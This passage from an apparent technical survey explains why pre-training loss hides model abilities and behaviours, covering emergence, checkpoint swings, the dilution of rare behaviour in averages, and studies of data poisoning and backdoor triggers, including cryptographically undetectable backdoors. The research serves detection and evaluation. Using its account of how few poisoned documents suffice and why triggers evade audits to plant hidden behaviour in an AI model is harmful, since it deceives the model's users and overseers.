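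Du and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing accuracy on MMLU and C-Eval with continuous measures. The probability given to the correct option also stayed flat until the loss fell to the threshold, and then rose. The Brier score, a squared error over the options for which lower is better, also improved once the loss passed the threshold, but it had already been improving before then. The Brier score can improve without any gain in knowledge. On a four-option question, a model that puts all its probability on a random option scores 1.5 on average, while one that splits its probability evenly scores 0.75, and neither strategy requires any knowledge of the answer. Accumulating errors don't explain the MMLU threshold in any obvious way either, because each answer is a single choice.

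Another reply concerns chance in training. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models to add numbers, varying only the random seed, which sets details such as the starting parameters. It tested the models on longer sums and scored each by its highest loss on any token of the answer, a continuous measure. The models still fell into two clusters, so the metric alone does not explain the split between success and failure.

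On narrow tasks, the loss itself can fall suddenly. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 18,544 training runs on ten tasks with exact solutions, such as binary addition and searching a graph. On six of them, the best held-out loss barely improved over a wide range of training budgets and then dropped abruptly. The researchers used linear probes, simple classifiers trained on activations, to look for intermediate results inside the models. Before the loss on addition dropped, the models were already computing some of the carry digits. When the researchers erased the carry from the activations, accuracy on 16-digit binary sums fell by 41 percentage points, so the model was relying on it. These were small models trained on one task each, but the results show that a network can learn necessary parts of an ability while its loss hardly moves.

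The mirage argument is probably right about some abilities and wrong about others. For undesired behaviour, complete success is often what matters. For example, a cyberattack that fails at its last step may do little harm. A smoother metric can give earlier warning, but only if the evaluator already knows which steps to measure.

### Equal loss, unequal transfer

It helps to know the lowest possible loss when checking whether models with the same loss can differ. Nobody knows it for web text, so *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) used artificial text generated from sources with known probabilities. One source was a random grammar with a minimum loss of 3.196 nats. The models learned to fill in masked tokens. A linear probe then used their activations to identify hidden parts of a sentence's grammatical structure, with different parts for tasks A and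 B.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to spoil transfer | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The first two models had the same design and 235 million parameters each. Liu and colleagues gave the second an extra training objective that penalised usefulness on the later tasks. It scored about seven percentage points lower than the first on each task, but its loss differed by only 0.002 nats. The lookup table was an imaginary model whose activations are the true probabilities of each token. It has the lowest possible loss but the worst task results, because a simple classifier cannot extract the underlying grammar from a list of correct predictions.

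In a second example from Liu and colleagues, two networks make identical predictions through different computations. Every string contains as many opening brackets as closing ones, and a model must fill in one masked bracket. A network can do this with two neurons that count the visible brackets, or with a large number of neurons that have random weights and whose combined output is correct. Both networks have zero loss. But if the next task is to say how unbalanced an arbitrary string is, the counting network already computes the counts required.

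Liu and colleagues prove that the solution that transfers here is also the flattest, meaning that small changes to its parameters raise the loss least. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, ordinary training drifts towards flatter solutions once the loss has reached its minimum. In their experiments, flatter models transferred better. These results suggested that flatness could supplement the loss as a score, but *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) found that, in models trained on chemical formulas, the same measure of flatness improved almost steadily during pre-training while results on later tasks levelled off and fluctuated.

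No real language model has reached the minimum loss for its text, so the artificial experiments may exaggerate how much models with the same loss differ in ability. Differences still appear in more realistic experiments. *Nexus* (2026) presents a training method that, in models with up to 3 billion parameters, gives nearly the same pre-training loss as standard methods but better benchmark results.

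*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a worse loss even went with better results. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, and developers choose its strength before training. Han and colleagues trained versions of OLMo-2 with 1 billion parameters on 140 tokens of text per parameter.

| Strength of weight decay | Held-out loss | Increase in perplexity over the first model |
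|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the usual default) | 2.6088 | – |
| 0.3 | 2.6208 | 1.2% |
| 1.0 | 2.7064 | 10% |

A developer choosing by held-out loss would keep the first model. But after fine-tuning on six sets of reasoning problems, both of the others did noticeably better on average, and the one with a weight decay of 0.3 did best. Han and colleagues suggest that stronger weight decay organises information inside the model so that later training can use it more easily. In support, they found that linear probes predicted a text's sentiment and topic more accurately from the activations of models trained with stronger weight decay.

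The study covered models with up to 4 billion parameters and at most ten models in each group. Models with lower loss still tended to get better results. Han and colleagues also warn that for very large or long training runs, the benefit of a lower loss may outweigh the gain in adaptability.

### Checkpoints that change how they answer

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence that a model's computation can change in ways its loss doesn't show, in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*. They studied two model families, OLMo3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion), whose developers have published their training data and intermediate checkpoints. OLMo3 has hundreds of these checkpoints, and Wen and colleagues count more than 40 for Apertus.

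They built six tests in which a shallow pattern suggests one answer and the actual task requires another.

| Test | What the model reads | Answer from the shallow pattern | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | Film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative" swapped, then a favourable review | Positive | Negative |
| Repeated answers | Algebra problems whose answer is always 83, then a different one | 83 | 16 |
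| Successive answers | Sums with the answers 1, 2 and 3, then 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
| Plausible claims | Obviously true or false claims, then the claim that a day on Mercury is longer than its year | False | True |
| Intuitive answers | A bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| Personas | About 90 to 100 minor facts about a historical figure, then a question such as who the person's doctor was | None fixed in advance | The doctor's name |

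In the test with successive answers, OLMo3-32B was right 81% of the time after training on 2.17 trillion tokens. Its accuracy was 0% at 2.19 trillion tokens and 81.7% at 2.21 trillion. The collapse and recovery took 40 billion tokens, less than 2% of the model's training up to that point. The test had 494 questions, too many for chance to explain a fall to zero.

Similar swings appeared in all six tests and in both families. For example, given the facts about Hitler, OLMo3-32B named him about 90% of the time from 2 trillion tokens onwards, but its accuracy on questions that required a further step, such as naming his doctor, varied between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. That range is less reliable because it comes from five questions, each asked 200 times. The smaller models often gave the shallow answer throughout training, and the larger ones switched back and forth on harder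 tasks.

Meanwhile, the pre-training loss appeared stable, and so did scores on ten ordinary datasets covering sentiment, topics, mathematics and general knowledge. This counts against the idea that the checkpoints were simply erratic. Wen and colleagues also tested other explanations:

- **The metric.** The swings remained when they replaced accuracy with the difference between the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers, so this was not the mirage that Schaeffer and colleagues described.
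- **Trouble with the format.** In every test except the one on personas, they compared the probabilities of fixed answers, so a model could not fail by phrasing its answer badly.
- **Unstable training steps.** One further training step barely changed the answers, even at a high learning rate (the size of each adjustment). Averaging the parameters of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.
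- **Too little training.** The models had read 9 to 90 times as much text as the usual rule for efficient training recommends.

Their explanation, still a conjecture, is that shallow and general computations compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training data may decide which one wins. One small experiment supports this. They continued training an OLMo3-32B checkpoint on data selected from periods when the original model had moved towards one kind of answer or the other. This kept the model's answers to the successive-answer test of the intended kind, while with randomly chosen data they kept switching between the two kinds.

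Wen and colleagues found changes that differed from one dataset to another, although their description of models hopping between being "parrots" and being intelligent suggests that the whole model changes at once. With flipped labels, a checkpoint's performance on one set of film reviews had a correlation of only 0.43 with its performance on another, and almost none with its performance on classifying topics. They inferred the computations from the models' answers and did not trace them inside the network.

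The differences between checkpoints carried over into later training. Earlier researchers had found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. When Wen and colleagues applied the same fine-tuning to many checkpoints, some became measurably more likely to choose misaligned answers, and others became slightly safer.

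They then picked two OLMo3-32B checkpoints, one at 4.5 trillion tokens that had done consistently well on their tests and one at 4.9 trillion that had done consistently badly. Both received the same post-training on 49,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 safety examples. The researchers attacked the models by writing the beginning of a harmful answer and letting the model continue. The earlier checkpoint's model withstood 53% of these attacks, and the later one's withstood 21%. After separate training in mathematics, the earlier checkpoint also scored higher on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with 36.3% against 29.8%. Because the two checkpoints were chosen for their extreme scores, they can't show how large such differences usually are. But the earlier one also beat several checkpoints near the two, as well as the final pre-training checkpoint, so more pre-training did not make a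 model safer.

### What the loss settles

These swings are compatible with the smooth curves that Du and colleagues found. Predicting ordinary text constantly requires vocabulary, common facts and familiar kinds of reasoning, so a model without them would have a higher loss. Loss therefore predicts broad, commonly used abilities well, as long as the models being compared have similar training data.

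But ordinary text seldom distinguishes a model that continues the sequence 1, 2, 3 from one that works out each sum, because the next number is usually 4 and both models then receive the same score. As with the two maze agents, only inputs on which their predictions differ can distinguish them.

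## How an average hides behaviour confined to rare contexts

Two models can get almost the same score on held-out text while behaving very differently on some of its inputs, if those inputs are rare enough. Suppose a model predicts ordinary web pages well but has learned dangerous errors about one rarely prescribed medicine. Its loss on pages about that medicine may be very high, but so few held-out pages mention it that the average barely changes.

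### The dilution rule

Divide the held-out tokens into a rare part, with share $\pi$, and the rest. The loss is then

$$L = \pi L_{\text{rare}} + (1-\pi)\,L_{\text{rest}}.$$

If a behaviour changes the loss on the rare part by $\Delta$ and changes nothing else, the average moves by $\pi\Delta$.

Donoway and colleagues use this rule in a simple model of learning. Their data are a mixture of groups of inputs that don't overlap, each with a rule of its own. A model that learns the rule for one group, and so saves $\Delta$ bits on each example in it, lowers its expected loss over the whole mixture by only about $\pi\Delta$ bits per example. The arithmetic is the same per token, and for behaviour that makes predictions worse. Donoway and colleagues offer the model as an illustration, because in a real network several effects interact. In particular, learning about one group can change predictions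 elsewhere. If the loss on the rest changes by $\Delta_{\text{rest}}$, the full formula is

$$L' - L = \pi\Delta + (1-\pi)\,\Delta_{\text{rest}}.$$

The second term covers side effects, which can matter more than the behaviour itself.

Leaving side effects out for now, if a behaviour affects one token in a million and adds 5 nats to the loss each time, the true token gets only 1/148 of the probability it would otherwise have had, but the average loss rises by 0.000005 nats. A loss of 2.5 nats would become 2.500005, and perplexity would rise from 12.18249 to 12.18255. Han and colleagues reported losses in their study of weight decay to four decimal places, which is too few to show such a change.

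Even severe errors in a rare context barely change the average, because the loss is logarithmic. If a model gives the true tokens a billion times too little probability, its loss rises by about 21 nats on each one. When about one token in a million is affected, the average rises by only 0.00002 nats.

Two models whose average losses differ by 0.001 nats could still differ by 10 nats on one token in 10,000. Because $\pi$ is a share of tokens, it can be smaller than the share of documents that set off the behaviour. If one document in 10,000 sets off a behaviour, and the behaviour changes 10 of the document's 1,000 tokens, $\pi$ is one in a million.

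### How much text a test would need

In principle, a large enough held-out set would reveal even a shift of 0.000005 nats. The difficulty is that the loss varies a great deal from one token to the next. Assume a standard deviation of 2 nats per token, and treat the tokens as independent. The average over $n$ tokens then has a standard error of $2/\sqrt{n}$. By the usual 5% standard, a shift counts as real if it reaches 1.96 standard errors, so even an evaluator who knows exactly what a normal model would score needs

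$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 2}{0.000005}\right)^2 \approx 6 \times 10^{11}\ \text{tokens}.$$

With these 600 billion tokens, the test would miss the behaviour about half the time, because random variation puts the measured shift below the threshold as often as above it. Catching the behaviour 80% of the time takes about twice as much text. If the evaluator has to estimate the normal score by running a second model on different text, each model needs double that amount. Real tokens also carry less information than independent ones, because they come in documents that are easy or hard to predict throughout.

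Scoring both models on the same tokens removes most of the variation from the comparison. A surprising name or a misprint is hard for both models, so its effect largely cancels when the evaluator subtracts one loss from the other. The remaining noise is the variation in that difference from token to token. The two middle rows below use assumed values.

| What the evaluator measures | Standard deviation (nats) | Tokens needed |
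|---|---|---|
| One model's loss, against a known normal score | 2 | 600 billion |
| Difference between two fairly similar models | 0.3 | 14 billion |
| Difference between two very similar models | 0.1 | 1.5 billion |
| Difference between two models identical except for the behaviour | 0.005 | 3.8 million |

In the last case, the behaviour is even easier to detect than the formula implies. If the models' predictions match exactly everywhere else, a single token on which they differ reveals it, and 3 million tokens have a 95% chance of containing at least one.

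Separately trained models are never this similar, because they differ a little on almost every token. Even if neither has a hidden behaviour, the averages of two models trained with different random seeds will usually differ by more than 0.000005 nats. A large enough sample would then prove that the averages differ, but not that a hidden behaviour caused the difference. The evaluator could instead look at the individual tokens with the largest gaps, but would still need a suitable second model, and often there isn't one.

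All of this assumes that the behaviour appears somewhere in the held-out text. A small sample can miss it by chance. If it occurs at one token in a million, a test set of 1.5 million tokens has a 22% chance of containing no example, and using more text solves this. But if the behaviour depends on a trigger that ordinary text never contains, $\pi$ is zero, so $\pi\Delta$ is zero however large $\Delta$ is, and more text doesn't help. For example, the trigger could be a sequence of ten tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are $10^{50}$ such sequences, so nobody will come across it by chance.

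### How little data a trigger takes

Researchers can check this reasoning on test models with a planted behaviour, because they know the trigger and its effect. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make it write gibberish after a trigger.

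They then had the models continue 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what the models wrote. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had noticeably broken down. With 250 or 500 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. With 100, the models did not learn the behaviour.

Souly and colleagues found that an attack's success depends on the number of planted documents, whereas earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training data. In a further experiment, they continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters on data that contained between 0.1% and 5% planted examples. Success again depended mainly on how many of these examples the model had seen. The model behaved normally without the trigger, even when given a similar-looking phrase.

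Dilution gets worse as training sets grow, because the same number of documents makes up a smaller share of the data. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Suppose triggered text made up the same share of the held-out tokens, and the behaviour changed the loss on each of those tokens by 5 nats. The average loss would change by 0.00018 nats for the smallest model and 0.000008 for the largest. To detect the second change without a matching model for comparison, an evaluator would need about 240 billion tokens, nearly as many as the 260 billion the model was trained on.

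These experiments don't establish that 250 documents would be enough for much larger models. All the models trained from scratch had fairly short training runs for their size, and in the 6.9-billion-parameter model the behaviour slowly weakened during further training on clean text.

### Triggers that survive trillions of tokens

*Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) shows that triggers can survive much longer training. It describes a family of open French and English models trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens, with two harmless triggers planted for safety research. One makes the model switch from English to French, and the other from English to German. The researchers tested the triggers on 1,000 web documents newer than the training data.

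| Model size (parameters) | Switched to French | Switched to German | Trigger share of all tokens, labelled "%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 91.2% | 89.6% | 3.33 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 8 billion | 98.9% | 98.3% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 24 billion | 99.3% | 99.0% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The last column is ambiguous because it is labelled as a percentage but described in the text as a ratio. This is one token in 2 to 4 million if the figure is a percentage, or one in 20,000 to 40,000 if it is a ratio. Even at the higher frequency, a change of 5 nats on each of these tokens would move the average by at most 0.00025 nats.

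The models were trained on each planted example only once, and the triggers still worked nearly every time. The 8-billion-parameter model had the smallest share of planted text but did better than the smallest model, which suggests that larger models learn such a rule from fewer examples. Every *Gaperon* model contains the triggers, so there is no otherwise identical model without them to compare against, and no direct measure of how much they worsen ordinary prediction.

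In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied how the triggers work inside the models, and their results suggest why the triggers may worsen the average score only slightly. They ran the models on English passages followed by either the real trigger or a fake one of the same length. They then used activation patching, copying activations from the runs with the real trigger into the runs with the fake one, and measured how much more probable a French or German continuation became.

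The models detected the trigger early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through their layers. Attention heads are the parts of a network that move information from one token's position to another. For each model and language, the researchers picked the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger and the ten that mattered most when the text really was in French or German. The two lists shared three to six heads. Measured as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one, the overlap was between 0.18 and 0.43, while chance would give less than 0.01.

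So the trigger seems to work largely by activating components that the model already uses to choose its output language. Learning to activate existing components, rather than learning a whole new ability, takes up little of the model's capacity for predicting ordinary text. This is an inference from the overlap, and other evidence is mixed. Disabling the shared heads made the models clearly worse at predicting German text, with or without the trigger, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues think this is because the models were trained on so much French that it became a default. They also leave open whether harmful behaviours reuse existing components in the same way.

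### Perplexity with and without the trigger

*Poisoning the corpora of protein design systems during pre-training and retrieval* (Koilakos, Provatas and colleagues, 2026) allows a more direct comparison because it also includes matching models trained on clean data. The models predict a protein's amino acid sequence, much as language models predict words. The study covers two model designs with about 300 million parameters and 24 training runs with a planted trigger. In each of these runs, the model learned to follow the trigger with a particular sequence.

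On prompts without the trigger, perplexity fell from about 15.5 early in training to about 12 at the end in both clean and altered models, so these curves did not show which models had been altered. When the researchers supplied the trigger followed by the planted sequence, the altered models had a perplexity close to 1, meaning they predicted the sequence almost with certainty. The clean models' perplexity ranged from 1.65 to 17.3 across the same sequences.

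The matching curves in the first comparison do not rule out a small gap in held-out loss. Koilakos and colleagues appear to have computed perplexity without the trigger on sequences the models had generated themselves. This measures how confident each model is in its own output, and two equally confident models can predict real proteins with different accuracy.

The altered models predicted the planted sequences better than clean models did, by between about 0.5 and 2.9 nats per amino acid. If a developer sets aside part of a contaminated collection for testing, that part may contain planted sequences too, and the hidden behaviour would then slightly improve the altered model's score.

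Other kinds of model show the same contrast between ordinary and triggered inputs. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned chat models to show a planted behaviour under certain conditions. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of conversations that met those conditions, while the KL divergence from the original model on ordinary chats stayed below 0.006 nats per token. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied language models that write by filling in masked tokens over several rounds. They found that a planted trigger almost always worked and left output quality on ordinary inputs largely intact.

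### When clean perplexity does rise

Planted text can nevertheless leave a mark on ordinary predictions if there is enough of it. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with examples of a triggered behaviour, either gibberish or a switch to French. They compared each with a clean model of the same design that had trained on the same number of tokens. On clean held-out text, the altered models had a higher perplexity, and the gap grew with the planted share $\varepsilon$ of the training tokens, roughly as a power law:

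$$\frac{P_{\text{altered}}}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\varepsilon^{a}$$

Here $P$ is perplexity, and $C$ and $a$ are fitted constants that depend on the model's size and how long it has trained.

This is consistent with the dilution rule. The clean text did not contain the trigger, so $\pi\Delta$ was zero and the whole rise came from side effects, the $\Delta_{\text{rest}}$ term. Part of the rise may have occurred because the model trained on less ordinary text, since planted text takes up some of a fixed training budget.

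The exponent $a$ determines how quickly the mark fades at smaller doses. Halder and colleagues prove that it should be 2 in the simplest case, where the training objective changes smoothly with $\varepsilon$ and the clean model sits exactly at the minimum of its loss. A little planted text then moves the parameters by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$. Near the minimum, the loss rises with the square of that distance, so the damage is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$.

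The measured exponents were not whole numbers, so real training must break one of these assumptions. Halder and colleagues suggest that the importance of rare examples is the reason, and they test the idea in a simplified regression problem. In one version, each feature of the data has only a few clean examples, and a single planted example can overwhelm them. A small fraction of the features, proportional to $\varepsilon$, then goes badly wrong while the rest are unharmed, so this is another case of dilution. In the other version, every feature has plenty of clean examples, and the planted ones shift all the features slightly. For one plausible choice of how heavily the data depend on rare examples, the exponent is 1/2 in the first version and 1 in the second.

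Suppose that perplexity rises by 1% when 1% of the training text is planted. From this invented figure, the table uses the power law to extrapolate to smaller doses, down to the share of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data that the 250 documents make up.

| Exponent | Rise in perplexity at a planted share of 0.00016% |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.013% |
| 1 | 0.00016% |
| 2 | 0.00000003% |

Even the largest of these would be hard to distinguish from the effect of a different random seed. The extrapolation is only a rough guide, because Halder and colleagues used larger doses than most studies of triggers. They warn that the law may not hold for very small doses and call for more experiments with them.

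The protein models do not quite fit this result, because their curves without the trigger looked the same even when planted examples made up 1% of the training sequences. Perplexity on generated sequences may have been too noisy and indirect to reveal a small difference. The rise that Halder and colleagues measured is visible only in comparison with an otherwise identical model trained on clean data. A developer with a single model would see a slightly disappointing loss, which could have many causes, and would learn nothing about the trigger or what it does.

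### Behaviour that no efficient test can find

A tester could also search for triggers by trying unusual inputs beyond the held-out text. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that this search is infeasible for some planted behaviours.

In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on held-out applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. The company could sell this service to applicants.

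According to the theorem, a dishonest trainer can add such a mechanism to any classifier. Even if a tester can query both the original and the altered version, any efficient method has only a negligible probability of finding an input on which they differ. The two versions must therefore have practically the same held-out accuracy. Pairing, which helped so much in the earlier calculation, doesn't help here because every difference the tester observes is zero.

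The proof relies on digital signatures, which are codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a private key can produce. To find an input that activates the mechanism, a tester would have to forge a signature. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that a tester who obtained examples of such inputs still couldn't make new ones.

The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- Secure digital signatures exist.
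- The trainer is malicious and builds the mechanism on purpose.
- The tester has a realistic amount of computing time. With unlimited time, one could try every possible input.
- The tester sees only inputs and outputs, not the model's code or parameters.

It also concerns classifiers, not models that write text. It is not evidence that the triggers in *Gaperon* are this well hidden, or that behaviour learned by accident would be.

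This theorem doesn't cover testers who can inspect the model's parameters, but inspection isn't always enough. Goldwasser and colleagues prove separately that, for two simple learning methods built on random features, one of them a network with a single hidden layer, a trainer can hide a mechanism even from a tester who has all the parameters and the training data. The trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. These proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, and the paper leaves open whether the same is possible for other popular training methods.

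A more reliable defence is to control the training. The client could supply the random numbers, or have several independent servers generate them together, and require a mathematical proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm. Producing this proof takes considerably more computation than the training alone. The defence also works only if the client knows which algorithm to run, and many clients hire an outside company for that expertise.

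Another option is to add random noise to each input before classifying it, which can mask a slight alteration. The client has to know roughly how large the alterations are, and a trainer who knows what noise to expect can design the mechanism to withstand it. Too much noise also makes the answers to ordinary inputs worse. A little extra training by the client may not help, since the mechanism based on signatures can survive it.

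Behaviour planted through training data is probably easier to find than the theorem's worst case. Goldwasser and colleagues point to existing statistical methods that look for traces of planted examples in a model's activations, and think such behaviour would probably be detectable to someone with full access. But the *Gaperon* study gives a reason for caution, because a search for unusual activations may find nothing if a trigger works through the same attention heads as ordinary French or German.

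## Why some abilities appear only under particular prompts

A planted trigger is an extreme case of how every language model's answers depend on context. A model has a separate conditional distribution $q(y \mid x)$ over answers $y$ for each context $x$, and a small change to the context can change that distribution a great deal. An ability can therefore fail under one prompt and work reliably under another, even if nobody set out to hide it.

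The dilution rule extends to any number of contexts:

$$L = \sum_x p(x)\,L(x)$$

Here $L(x)$ is the average loss on continuations of context $x$, and the weight $p(x)$ is how often that context occurs in text, regardless of how often users type it. A bare exam question may be one of the most common things people send to a model, but it is rare on web pages, where questions usually come with a title, an author and a discussion.

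### Imitating typical authors

Suppose a medical question has only two possible answers, one right and one wrong. On web forums, a fifth of the people who answer it are experts, who are right 90% of the time. The rest are right 15% of the time, so 70% of all the answers are wrong.

A model could know all of this and still do best by giving the right answer 30% of the time.

| Probability the model gives to the right answer | Loss per answer (nats) |
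|---|---|
| 30% (matches the forum) | 0.611 |
| 50% | 0.693 |
| 90% (matches the experts) | 1.643 |
| 99% | 3.227 |

The model would incur a penalty of about 1 nat per answer if it answered like an expert by default. But if the page identifies the author as a specialist, the best prediction gives the correct answer a probability of 90%, with a loss of 0.325 nats. The model's loss is optimal in both contexts, although the model looks ignorant by default and well informed when the page identifies a specialist.

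The model can also use the text so far to infer whether the author is an expert. If the author has already answered one similar question correctly, the probability that they are an expert rises from 20% to 60%, and the best predictor then gives the right answer 60% of the time. After two correct answers, these figures are 90% and 82.5%. These calculations assume that an author's answers are independent of each other. An evaluator who puts two solved questions at the top of a prompt could therefore raise accuracy from 30% to 82.5%, although the examples contain no information about the question being tested.

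*TruthfulQA* (2021), a test made of questions that many people get wrong, uses the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that have a high likelihood on the training distribution. It contrasts them with mistakes in multiplication, which a model makes because it has not learned its data well enough. *Truthful AI* (2021) argues that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, probably repeats common falsehoods because it is good at its training objective. When asked for the closest supermarket, GPT-3 named the corner of Main Street and Elm Street. Somebody could plausibly have written that answer, but GPT-3 had no information about where the user was.

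In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose that models learn to recognise groups of truthful and untruthful authors by features that each group's writing shares. The researchers could predict from a model's activations, before it answered, whether its answer would be truthful. Fine-tuning a model on one set of facts also made it more truthful about topics outside that set. Both results fit the hypothesis, but the first might also occur if the model merely tracked its confidence in each answer.

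*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) describes a model that learned chess by predicting records of games. The model played worse when it started from positions reached by random moves. A probe trained to read the players' skill from the model's activations classified 99.4% of these games as low-skill, which suggests that the model was continuing the games as weak players would. When the researchers added a vector for high skill to the activations, the model won up to 2.6 times as many of these games. The same vector helped only slightly in games from the normal starting position.

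In *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) conclude that a base model's output is a plausible continuation of its prompt, and that evaluators can't assume it is an attempt at the right answer. They found passages in a pre-training collection that demonstrate faulty reasoning for teaching purposes, including a common mistake about supply and demand. A base model trained on such text might continue "Answer:" with a wrong option, followed by an explanation of why it is wrong.

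### Answers that need intermediate steps

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. If a text reads "47 × 86 =", the model has to do the whole multiplication before it writes the first digit. If the text already includes the steps 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282, the model only has to add the two results. So the answer, 4,042, can be improbable right after the equals sign but almost certain after these steps.

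Unlike imitating a typical author, being unable to do a sum at once raises the model's loss. But the held-out text also contains worked solutions, which the model may predict very well.

A model's accuracy can depend on how often it writes out its reasoning. Suppose it does so in 2% of its responses to a certain kind of prompt, and is right 80% of the time when it does and 10% of the time when it doesn't. Its overall accuracy is $0.02 \times 0.8 + 0.98 \times 0.1$, or 11.4%. A prompt that always makes it write out its reasoning would raise this to 80% without changing what the model has learned.

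In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google put eight problems with worked solutions before each question, a method they named chain-of-thought prompting. PaLM, a base model with 540 billion parameters, solved 57% of the word problems in GSM8K with this prompt, up from 18% when the examples gave only the answers. Later that year, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues got a similar effect without examples. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised the score of a post-trained version of GPT-3 on the same test from 10.4% to 40.7%.

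In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed only the first two tokens of a base model's response and let it generate the rest. Starting Olmo-3-7B's response with a full stop and two line breaks, then "Okay", raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 42% to 78%. A version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. Starting Qwen3-14B's response with "Alright," raised its accuracy from 72% to 87%.

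Some other openings led to about twice as many tokens but did worse than no fixed opening, so longer responses alone don't explain the gain. Training by reward seems to work partly by making the useful opening more likely. Its probability rose from 0.14 to 0.65 in the Olmo model, and from 0.04 to 0.58 in the Qwen model. The predictions of the base model and the trained model differed most on the first two tokens. After that, given the same preceding text, they were nearly the same.

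### Sampling the same model differently

Which abilities appear also depends on how text is sampled from the model. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) kept the prompt and parameters fixed and sampled in a way that favoured complete responses with a high probability under the base model.

Suppose a model can start its answer in two ways. Opening A has a probability of 0.4 and only one possible continuation. Opening B has a probability of 0.6 and splits into three continuations of 0.2 each. Low-temperature sampling, the usual way to make a model less random, sharpens each choice of token separately. If it squares the probabilities of the two openings and rescales them, A's share falls from 40% to 31%. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses instead gives A a weight of 0.16 and B a weight of 3 × 0.04, or 0.12, so A's share rises to 57%. The second method favours openings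 with one likely continuation over those with many unlikely ones.

Karan and Du raised each response's probability to the fourth power instead of squaring it. Nobody can compute the probabilities of all possible responses, so their program repeatedly rewrites part of a draft and tends to keep the more probable versions. They tested this on the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
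|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low-temperature sampling | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Sampling from whole-response probabilities | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Training by reward on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Low-temperature sampling alone accounts for about three-quarters of the gain on MATH500. Much of the base model's apparent weakness came from unlucky sampling, because one improbable token early on can spoil a long solution. The full method generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

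Sampling many answers also reveals abilities that a single answer hides. Karan and Du cite earlier studies in which base models overtook their own reward-trained versions once each had enough attempts. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that the company's open base model solved 60.4% of the programming contest problems in LiveCodeBench at the first attempt and 82.9% within eight. On AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, it solved 96.7% within 32 attempts. Each AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 32 random guesses would succeed only about 3% of the time.

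Such results don't show that ordinary web text is enough to produce these abilities. The last stage of pre-training for Yandex's model used 280 billion tokens aimed at reasoning and acting as an agent. Olmo-3-7B was trained on many artificial reasoning traces before post-training, 83% of which begin with "Okay".

### Notation and layout

Chess games usually appear in text as lists of moves in Portable Game Notation (PGN), such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6". Another notation, FEN, describes a single position by listing the pieces on each row of the board, along with details such as whose turn it is. As *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) explains, any legal list of moves leads to exactly one position, so the same problem can appear as a list of moves, a FEN position or a question in plain English.

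A language model that has read many chess game records has had constant practice at predicting the next move in PGN, but it may have had hardly any at answering "What should White play here?" in a conversation. A low loss on held-out game records would be good evidence that the model can continue a game in PGN, but weak evidence that it can answer the question. An evaluator who asks only in English could conclude that the model plays badly.

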